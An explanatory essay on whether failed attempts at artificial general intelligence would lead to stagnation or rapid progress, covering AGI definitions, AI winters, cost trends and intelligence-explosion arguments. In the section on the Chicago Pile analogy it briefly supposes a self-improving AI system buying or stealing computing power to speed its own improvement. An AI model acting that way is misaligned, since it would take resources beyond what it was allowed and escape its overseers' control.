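# If attempts at artificial general intelligence fail: stagnation or rapid progress

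## What counts as a failed attempt, and what could follow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and their leaders sometimes name a year by which it will exist. Suppose a company names 2028. By the end of that year, its system writes good software, proves new theorems and drafts contracts, but it still makes things up and cannot learn an unfamiliar job over a few weeks the way a new employee does. Research might then stall for years on problems that nobody foresaw. Or the system might earn enough money, and do enough of the research itself, that the next attempt goes faster.

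One such date has already passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, expected AI to pass human intelligence by the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLive (2024) quoted his definition of AGI, "smarter than the smartest human", and a looser date of "within two years". Mint's *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026* reported that in January 2026 he gave the end of that year instead. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), cites a post of 31 August 2026 in which Musk revised the date again and expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus is a committed critic who has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, but the dates he cites are on record.

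Then in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) contrasted his view of the technology with that of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who replied that there is still no fully autonomous car and no robot that comes close to an eight-year-old.

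### One system, two verdicts

Whether an attempt has failed depends on the definition of AGI. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because large language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The laboratory's 2028 system easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's if employers still need people for most jobs.

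Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains the gap by separating generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. Definitions of AGI differ in how much of each they require, and they vary widely on ability alone. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, while Musk set it above the smartest human. A system could meet the first definition for years without meeting the second, so a date or probability for AGI means little unless the definition is given.

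Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried this out more systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and ran it through five families of definition and one sceptical position:

- Definitions based on task performance certified the claim.
- Definitions that sort systems into levels of capability did not, and neither did those that use human psychological tests or those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.
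- Economic definitions gave no verdict, for want of evidence that the systems had replaced labour.
- The sceptical position rejects the yes-or-no question.

One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of it is out of date. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private set. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later, interactive version of the test, in the organisers' standard set-up, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports these figures, along with the organisers' warning that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI. A system's successor can therefore overturn a verdict of failure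 within about a year, while the dispute over definitions continues.

In the weeks after Astra's release, people in the field disagreed about whether it was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society observed, neither gave a definition or a test. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

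Whether an attempt has failed also depends on who defines AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the systems, and reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models already reach a kind of AGI. A laboratory that has missed its target date can avoid admitting failure by choosing an easier definition, while one with a very hard target can miss it and still build a system that most people would call a triumph.

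### Four ways to fall short

A failed attempt is a project or approach aimed at AGI that ends, is stopped, or misses its stated date without reaching it, whatever else it produced. This is a wide category, and it covers at least four quite different outcomes:

- The project ends with nothing usable. The money has gone, and what remains is the knowledge that this approach did not work, provided that somebody writes it down.
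- The system is useful but not general. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the structure of proteins, has this profile (superhuman in one domain, no help outside it), and a project that aimed at AGI could end up with something similar.
- The system is general but cannot keep improving itself. It has a go at almost any request, yet it is weaker than people at some of the work that AI research depends on, such as choosing which experiment is worth running.
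- Somebody stops the attempt on purpose. This could be the laboratory, its investors or a government. The chips, the staff and the half-finished system may all still be there.

A general system that cannot improve itself is hard to classify, because it counts as AGI under a loose definition but as a failure under a strict one. It is certainly a failure for a laboratory that planned for the system to build its own successor.

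What follows a failed attempt depends partly on what it leaves behind. A narrow but useful system brings in revenue, and a general one can also take over part of the research. A deliberate stop reveals little about how hard the remaining technical problems were. In the year the date passes, it may be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. A system that looks stuck may be a few months from a fix, and a laboratory has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true.

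### Three things that can stall

People who say that "AI has stalled" may be referring to the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time), funding, or diffusion (the spread of existing AI systems into use).

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between a capability, its deployment and the resulting change in society, which they expect to follow different timelines. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions probably explains some of that 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move such answers by ten to 15 years, but most of it seems to reflect a real expectation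 that deployment will trail far behind capability.

The best AI can stop improving while its use grows. In an invented example, the laboratory's 2028 system checks building plans against fire regulations. Each check costs $4,000 in computing, while a human reviewer charges $500, so only a few firms in a great hurry buy it. No better system ever comes out, so in 2033 the best AI still misreads the same unusual buildings as in 2028.

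However, the price keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task drops at least fourfold a year, because each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms need about a third of the computation for the same result. With a fourfold drop each year, the check costs $1,000 after one year, $250 after two and about $16 after four. By 2030 it costs less than the human reviewer, and by 2032 every small builder can run one on each draft. At the same rate, a job that costs $1 billion today costs about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "Cognitive Industrialization" and stress that it requires no further breakthrough at the frontier.

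Most of the fourfold drop in the example comes from better algorithms, which depend on research that needs funding. If the disappointment of 2028 ends that research too, leaving only the hardware gain, the check still costs about $530 after five years and takes six to become cheaper than the human. So use can grow without advances at the frontier, but much more slowly if the research funding also ends. Genewein and colleagues add that costs may fall more slowly than they estimate if much of the new computing power goes into AI research, or if more advanced systems need far more of it to run.

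Funding and AI capabilities can also move in opposite directions, as November 2026 partly illustrates. AI shares fell for weeks as investors questioned whether spending on data centres would pay off, according to The National's *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally* (2026). Even after Nvidia rose 31.5% in one day, the US stock market was $5 trillion below its AI-driven peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*). Meanwhile, OpenAI released new models, Google's Gemini Neon drew very positive reactions, and mathematical proofs kept appearing, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. Share prices are only a rough guide to funding, though. The fall also had other causes, including technology outages, a change of control in Congress and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, so it did not simply reflect investors' view of the technology.

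### From stagnation to an intelligence explosion

Stagnation means the frontier improves little or not at all for several years, as in the fire-regulation example from 2028 to 2033. In a slowdown, the frontier keeps improving, but clearly more slowly than before. The example would have been a slowdown if every new system after 2028 had misread somewhat fewer buildings, but each gain had taken twice as long as it used to.

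An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in AI research, and the field has had more than one. A winter is different from technical stagnation, and either can happen without the other. Sarma and colleagues think another winter remains plausible and list a technical plateau, computing bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes. The last three could cause a winter even if the technology were working well. Sarma and colleagues largely assume in their own analysis that investment and improvement will continue, and they don't develop the stagnation scenario.

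At the other extreme is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the one before. Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger possibility, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the level already reached. In a simple version, progress follows dx/dt = kx², where x is the level of capability and k is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes six and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. No physical process can do this for long. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve well before the mathematical limit, but they regard it as unknown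 at what point this would happen in AI research.

The definition doesn't require the systems that do the improving to be AGI. A system that falls short of AGI could still set off an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at the right parts of AI research, which is why failure and rapid progress are compatible.

### Four views of what failure leads to

- On the collapse view, failure drives away money and people, and so halts progress.
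- On the plateau view, failure leaves the frontier flat while existing systems spread and become cheaper.
- On the delayed-jump view, failed attempts change little until a missing idea arrives, after which progress is sudden.
- On the compounding view, systems short of AGI are useful enough to fund and speed up their successors.

The main cruxes seem to be these:

- Whether investors stay after a disappointment. The collapse view needs them to leave, and the compounding view needs them, or the system's paying customers, to stay.
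- Whether the obstacle is one missing idea or a large number of smaller problems. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes, according to Genewein and colleagues, which favours the compounding view a little. But those gains made known abilities cheaper, and a missing ability may be a different sort of problem.
- Whether AI systems add to research faster than the remaining problems get harder. If they do not, something like the plateau view follows even with generous funding.
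- How far earlier failures are a guide, given that their products were much less useful than today's.

Some of this disagreement may arise because people have different kinds of failure in mind. Collapse is most plausible if a project produces nothing usable, and compounding is most plausible if it produces a general system that helps with research. None of the four views fits a deliberate stop well, because what follows depends mostly on who stopped the work and for how long.

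## The case for stagnation after failure

Under both the collapse view and the plateau view, AI would improve little for years after a failed attempt, but only the collapse view depends on research funders giving up.

### The chain reaction of 1984

The collapse view usually describes a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press picks up their pessimism, funders cut budgets, and serious research stops. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) takes this description from the AI researcher Daniel Crevier. It credits the term "AI winter" to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Other accounts attribute the warning of an AI winter to Schank and John McDermott.

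*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the panel at that meeting, and it supports neither version. Drew McDermott of Yale, the moderator, described the worst case but thought it unlikely. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment would end funding at all. Minsky was not on the panel, and none of the panellists described a chain running from researchers through the press to funders. Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

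In Drew McDermott's worst case, the funders of AI all leave at about the same time. When he described it, the US defence research agency DARPA was paying for self-driving vehicles under its Strategic Computing Initiative, Japan was paying for a "fifth generation" of computers, and large companies were setting up AI groups. He imagined that five years later the vehicles did not drive, Japan had pulled out, every start-up had failed and the large companies had lost interest. Nobody could then get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. This outcome depends mainly on two assumptions. The funders have to leave at about the same time, since otherwise researchers could move from one to another. They also have to treat the field as a single thing, so that sound projects lose their money along with the bad ones.

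Schank's own argument gives a reason why this might happen:

- Large companies start AI groups faster than universities can train AI researchers, so they fill the groups with people who have read a book on the subject.
- The groups produce less than the companies expected. The technology may be sound and the staff may be good, but the work takes longer than anybody planned.
- The companies' presidents have spent millions by now, and they complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the people who run the research programmes.
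- Big business has a large say in what is in or out of favour in government, so public money for the science is at risk too.

This version of the argument is more persuasive than the popular one because it requires only that the technology be late, not worthless. A laboratory that promised AGI by 2028 and delivered a good but limited system could set off the same sequence.

Schank also worried that the boom was already damaging research. Companies and contract work were attracting people who might otherwise have done science, and an official at the defence research agency had told him that it had more research money than researchers to spend it. Schank admitted that he had not done what he once expected to do within ten years. He kept finding more reasons why the problems were hard, while fewer people worked on them. If he was right, research on the hardest problems can shrink while total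 spending is still rising, and a later cut then falls on a field that is already weak.

Most of the other panellists were more hopeful. John McDermott described four ways buyers might be disappointed: a system helps less than they hoped, their staff need more training than they thought, some projects fail completely, or finished systems make mistakes. In each case he expected the buyers to become better informed and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA had spent about three years at a naval electronics command, where practically every computing project he looked at ran into trouble, but the government kept buying such systems because some key projects succeeded. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks without bursting. He compared AI to biotechnology, where many companies had gone back to solid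 research after a period of incredible claims.

They turned out to be too optimistic. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, events had followed Drew McDermott's worst case by the end of the decade, and DARPA had dropped the self-driving vehicle. This happened even though John McDermott's own program, which configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, was saving the company a lot of money. So a few real successes don't guarantee that funders will stay, though one correct worst-case forecast is thin evidence for a general rule.

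### Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams"

Funders who leave can come back. Stagnation would be harder to reverse if it also reached the hardware, and Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, set out how it might. Vernor Vinge was a science-fiction writer who had long taught mathematics and computer science. By "the Singularity" he meant the point at which technology produces creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. His talk described futures in which that point never comes, beginning with a period that he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". It goes roughly like this:

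1. Nobody works out how to write the software for AI. Programming remains a job for human engineers, while computers keep getting more powerful.
2. Projects that try to use the extra power fail in more and more spectacular ways, until no amount of money can disguise the failure and the only option is to walk away.
3. Buyers want less of the advanced hardware, because nobody can make proper use of it.
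4. Manufacturers slow down their plans for better chips. Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips, comes to an end even though there may be no physical barrier in sight.
5. Research in materials science stalls, partly because it relied on new generations of computers. Simple and regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving.
6. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do the other technologies that would have depended on it.

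The fifth step makes this a loop. Poor software weakens the demand for hardware, weaker demand slows hardware progress, and slower hardware progress holds back the research that would have improved the software. If somebody found the missing software idea 20 years later, they would have to try it on machines not much better than the old ones.

It isn't obvious why buyers would lose interest in the third step, since people generally like faster computers. In an earlier talk, Vinge (2005) offered a possible reason, which he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". The greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

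E = k log H

With logarithms to base 10, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount, k, to the effectiveness of the software. Going from H = 10 to H = 100 doubles effectiveness from k to 2k, but going from a billion to ten billion raises it only from 9k to 10k, or about 11%. If each new generation of chips also costs more to develop than the last, the gain will eventually not be worth the money. The rule is at least partly a joke, and Vinge's slides give no data for it.

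Vinge opened the talk by saying that he still thought the Singularity more likely than this future, and he described the alternatives because a good scenario planner should always consider some. But he could point to real failures in enormous software projects at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control, which had cost billions and did not run.

The early steps look weaker now than they did in 2007. AI systems write a good deal of software. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent case in which AI converted Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also note that larger training runs have improved models highly predictably, at least over a limited range, which gives buyers a reason to want more hardware.

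The logarithmic rule may have held up better than the scenario based on it. Genewein and colleagues consider nearly the same relationship, in which steady gains in capability require exponentially more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms). They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year while better hardware and algorithms also make existing systems cheaper.

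Suppose that capability rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in effective compute, or about one unit a year at present. If spending levels off after a failed attempt, effective compute still grows about fourfold a year, and capability rises by log 4, or about 0.6 units a year. If chips also stop improving, as in Vinge's story, better algorithms alone, at threefold a year, add about 0.48 units. In this toy calculation, progress slows to about half its present rate when both spending and chips level off. Stagnation would require research on algorithms to end too, or an obstacle that extra computing would not remove.

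### Whether AGI companies would carry on

The main objection to the collapse view is that some of today's companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, were founded to build AGI, and a fall in share prices would not change what their founders want. In 1984 much of the private money for AI came from companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger, an oil-services firm, which had other businesses to return to. A company founded to build AGI has much less to fall back on, and its staff may see a crash as an interruption. On this argument, a crash in 2030 might only delay AGI by some years.

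But a determined laboratory still has to pay for data centres, and if it loses its investors, the money has to come from customers. Schank had already seen how relying on customers changed start-ups founded by AI researchers. He worried less about these start-ups than about large corporations, because their founders had been forced to learn how to build a product. But the more they learned about products, the less their products looked like AI. He thought this was fine as long as somebody was still doing the science. An AGI laboratory might survive a crash in the same way, by selling software that processes insurance claims, while doing little research on general intelligence for ten years.

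So the objection seems good against the strict collapse view, on which progress halts, but it is much weaker against the claim that progress would slow a lot. How much money the companies could count on after a disappointment and what effect regulation would have are separate questions.

The chain reaction might also stop at an earlier step, because it depends on funders learning of the disappointment and having no better source of information about what the systems are worth. A company that already uses an AI system every day knows whether it is useful, and probably cares less whether its supplier missed a date for AGI. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a large company said that its four-person AI group was looking for modest improvements it could apply straight away. He expected this kind of steady demand to flatten the cycle of boom and bust. Schank replied that he would like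 to see how it had worked out in two years. The bust suggests that there was too little of this demand then, but today's systems have far more users.

### Slow spread, with or without better AI

If this kind of demand lasts, the likely outcome is closer to the plateau view. The most capable systems would stop improving, but people would keep finding uses for existing ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the best-known account of how slowly this might go. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. The argument has four main premises:

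- AI affects society when people deploy it, and there is a long chain of causes between a new capability and a social effect.
- The chain has several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each. A large language model is a new capability, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. In early adoption, individuals use it to create simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations change how they work, and software might become extremely personalised.
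- Many of the limits lie outside the technology. People take time to learn new tools, organisations have to change their procedures, and legislators may have to change the law.
- A more capable system does not remove limits of this sort.

The main historical analogy for this view is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around many small motors. This took decades, and a better motor would not have helped much.

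In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that AI's impacts will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so their thesis does not predict that AI will stop improving. Interest in their essay rose after the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many people. They found this strange, because neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one would be evidence for or against their thesis. They add to the plateau view by describing the years after a failure. If a laboratory missed its date for AGI and capabilities stopped advancing, society would still have many existing AI abilities left to adopt.

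In the guide they defend the essay with several figures:

- Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.
- The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.
- ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the early rush consisted of curious people trying it out.

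These figures are from 2025 or before, and they describe an early stage. After the first one, GPT-5 came with a switch that automatically chose a thinking model when a question seemed to need it, and the use of such models rose dramatically. This supports the idea that use can grow without any advance in capability. But one product release also removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year, so we can't assume that every barrier will take decades to overcome. Air traffic control, another of their examples, has changed more slowly. It still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

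Critics have questioned whether slow effects would make AI an ordinary technology. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, since slow change early on could be followed by very abrupt change. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and criticise writers on AGI who treat it as if it would magically dissolve human institutions.

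The most important dispute about what follows a failed attempt is over AI systems that improve AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI by improving its own technical design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement is achieved.

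Their argument seems stronger for deployment than for research. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to consider malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation. An AI company that wants to use its own model to design the next one still needs chips and electricity, which are external bottlenecks too, but it doesn't have to wait for many of the institutions that slow down everybody else. Slow change in hospitals and law firms is therefore weak evidence that frontier AI research will be slow.

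### Cheaper copies of today's systems

The plateau view also holds that existing systems become cheaper, which Genewein and colleagues call Cognitive Industrialization. They estimate that costs fall by a factor of four each year through better hardware and algorithms alone. This estimate excludes growth in spending, the part of the trend that a sceptic would doubt most. At that rate, a job would cost about a millionth as much after ten years.

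The prices that AI companies charge have fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that puts the average fall at thirteenfold for tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Some of this fall comes from competition between suppliers. If a crash drove half of them out of business, the survivors might be able to raise their prices while their costs kept falling.

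Almost anyone could afford some of today's most expensive AI work if it cost a few dollars a run. Genewein and colleagues cite, for example, a run that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. They expect such work to become a commodity, with standard forms and interchangeable suppliers, much as manufactured goods did with mechanical industrialization. People would still do the cognitive tasks that the systems could not, and those tasks would become the bottlenecks.

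Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems working together, though they allow that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. Cognitive Industrialization would still apply after a plateau, except to work that needs the best available system, such as defending a network against an attacker who has one.

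AI can also be cheap without being widely used, so their argument needs to be read alongside Narayanan and Kapoor's. In the invented example of the system that checks building plans, the price fell from $4,000 to about $16 in four years. If the law requires a human inspector to sign every plan, most builders will still pay for the inspector, and the cheap check becomes an extra. In the plateau world, AI could therefore be extremely cheap while change is still quite slow, at least in regulated work.

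The main objection is that falling costs may depend on continued investment. In the building-plan example, the price fell much more slowly once research on algorithms ended. Hardware may also stop improving, as in Vinge's story, where manufacturers stop developing better chips when demand falls. The table gives the later cost of a job that costs $1 billion today, including cases where one or both sources of improvement fail.

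| What keeps improving | Cost after 6 years | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms (4 times a year) | $244,000 | $954 |
| Algorithms only (3 times a year) | $1.4 million | $17,000 |
| Hardware only (1.5 times a year) | $88 million | $17 million |
| Both for five years, then neither | $977,000 | $977,000 |
| Neither | $1 billion | $1 billion |

So the forecast holds up fairly well under a Vinge-style failure of hardware, but it is much more sensitive to the loss of research on algorithms. Genewein and colleagues say that some degree of Cognitive Industrialization remains highly plausible even if the trends last only another five years. The fourth row supports this, since the cost has by then fallen about a thousandfold.

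There is also reason to expect this research to outlast a disappointment over AGI. A company that has given up on AGI but still sells an AI product has a strong incentive to run it more cheaply, because each saving adds to its profit. Investors can support this work without believing in AGI. The research would be at risk mainly in a full collapse, where customers leave as well. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that costs would fall a millionfold in the ten years after a crash, but a fairly weak reason to doubt a large fall.

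Falling costs also help laboratories advance the frontier, which is a harder problem for the plateau view. If a laboratory can run its best system for a thousandth of the old price, it can run a thousand times as many copies on AI research for the same money. More efficient training would also let it train a more powerful model on the old budget. The frontier would stay flat only if the remaining obstacle were one that more computing doesn't remove, such as a system's inability to learn an unfamiliar job over a few weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there are many such obstacles. They report finding far more unsolved research problems on the way to self-improving AI than they had realised, and they think AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

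## The case for rapid progress after failure

AI researchers may be bad at finding new paradigms but still find one eventually, and on the delayed-jump view, progress would then be sudden. On the compounding view, progress doesn't require a new paradigm, because existing systems, though disappointing, already help to build better ones.

### A pile of bricks just below criticality

The best-known illustration of a delayed jump is the first nuclear reactor, a large pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started up at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared it to self-improving AI in a blog post, *Cascades Cycles Insight*, and worked out the comparison in more detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

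Everything depends on a number, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. If k is 0.5, 100 neutrons lead to 50, then 25, and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. Adding bricks raises k, because a neutron has more chances to hit a uranium atom before it escapes. The experiment went like this:

1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Before the team finished layer 57, they put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons and so kept k below 1.
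2. They pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off.
3. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, which makes 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

The last step between failure and success can be tiny, as it is in a nuclear reactor. Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Below criticality, where k is less than 1, a single neutron from outside starts a chain that contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1.001, the average grows without limit. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, in the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes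 the pile below the threshold as just a warm pile of bricks.

For AI, k would be the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. If a system has k just below 1, each improvement it makes to itself allows a slightly smaller one, and the process fades. Its developers would see a disappointing product. But the next version might have k just above 1 despite being only a little better. In that case, the failed attempt, like layer 56, would have completed most of the work needed for success.

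Growth can be slow even past the threshold. Fermi's pile had k = 1.0006, but about 0.6% of its neutrons arrived late, when the products of fission decayed. The prompt neutrons alone gave k = 0.9946, so the reaction depended on the late ones and grew slowly enough to control. If the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would resemble Fermi's pile. Yudkowsky worried about a system that could avoid such waits by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing more computing power.

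He set out three cases, and only one of them is an explosion:

- **k below 1, the "fizzle".** Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so self-improvement soon runs out.
- **k slightly above 1, the "combustion".** AI speeds up the whole economy gradually, as earlier technologies did.
- **Prompt k well above 1, the "explosion".** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before. And people have never been able to spend the gains from their inventions on faster neurons, whereas an AI system could spend its gains on better hardware and algorithms for itself.

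Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary argument heavily oversimplified and says he is not arguing by analogy. The nuclear pile shows that a process can have a threshold that is hard to detect before it is crossed, but it doesn't show that AI research has one. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, deny that any level of capability has this kind of significance. People also confuse the comparison with a claim about bombs, but as AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out, it is unrelated to the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought.

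Two things also suggest there would be more warning than the comparison implies. First, even before the last pull, each steady level on Fermi's instruments was higher than the one before. Second, more capable AI systems may raise the return on further AI research, whereas the number of neutrons in a pile does not affect k, which depends on the bricks and rods. An observer who measured how much AI was contributing to AI research might therefore see the threshold coming.

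### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

The 57th layer was made of the same bricks as the others, so the pile needs no new idea. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a jump that does need one. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks that large language models will never become AGI, however much computing and engineering companies add. His test is whether AI systems could start a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. His argument goes roughly like this:

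- A general learning algorithm exists, because people have one. The human cortex is more or less one design repeated many times, and the instructions for the brain fit into a fairly small genome. The same design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which helped anybody on the savannah. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".
- Nobody has worked out what it is. There are dozens of theories of the cortex, and they disagree with each other.
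- Language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text. This gives them a lot of ability quickly, but with a ceiling somewhere near existing human knowledge.
- A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty lies in getting such a system to do anything impressive. By then it has no human text to run out of, and little extra work takes it past the human level.

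Byrnes guesses that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to one far more capable than people would take zero to 30 person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into the leading language models of 2022. He expected this to happen probably between 2030 and 2050.

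This jump doesn't depend on AI systems improving AI systems. Byrnes accepts that self-improvement could shorten the last stretch, but he thinks that by the time a system is good enough at AI research to matter, it will already be good at everything else.

His view also doesn't require language models to stop improving. In a June 2026 update to his essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regretted the word "plateau". Each new version of the chess engine Stockfish easily beats the last, but nobody expects a chess engine to take over the world. Language models might likewise get better every year at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. So an attempt at artificial general intelligence could fail even if the models had excellent test scores, and such scores would not be strong evidence against his view.

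With so much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have found the algorithm already. Byrnes admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* estimates that large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies, and finds no argument convincing enough to expect one in AI. But Byrnes gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

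If Levent Alpoge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, the hypothesis is a weaker example for Byrnes. It still shows that an idea can stay hidden for more than a century while very good mathematicians look for it. But Alpoge used a language model to complete the proof, and Byrnes expects language models to help with the search for a new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If they help more than that, the "wrong" approach speeds up the arrival of the right one, which is close to the compounding view. Byrnes replies that he isn't sure this would matter, since he is mostly concerned with what happens after the new paradigm arrives.

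A long comment below Byrnes's essay attacks the speed of the jump:

- The first version of the new approach will be a poor one, and people will combine it with language models to get something useful sooner.
- A simple core doesn't imply quick development. Thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to get there.
- The first useful version will probably run on an enormous cluster of chips. More than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.
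- Even AlphaZero's approach would probably need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one.

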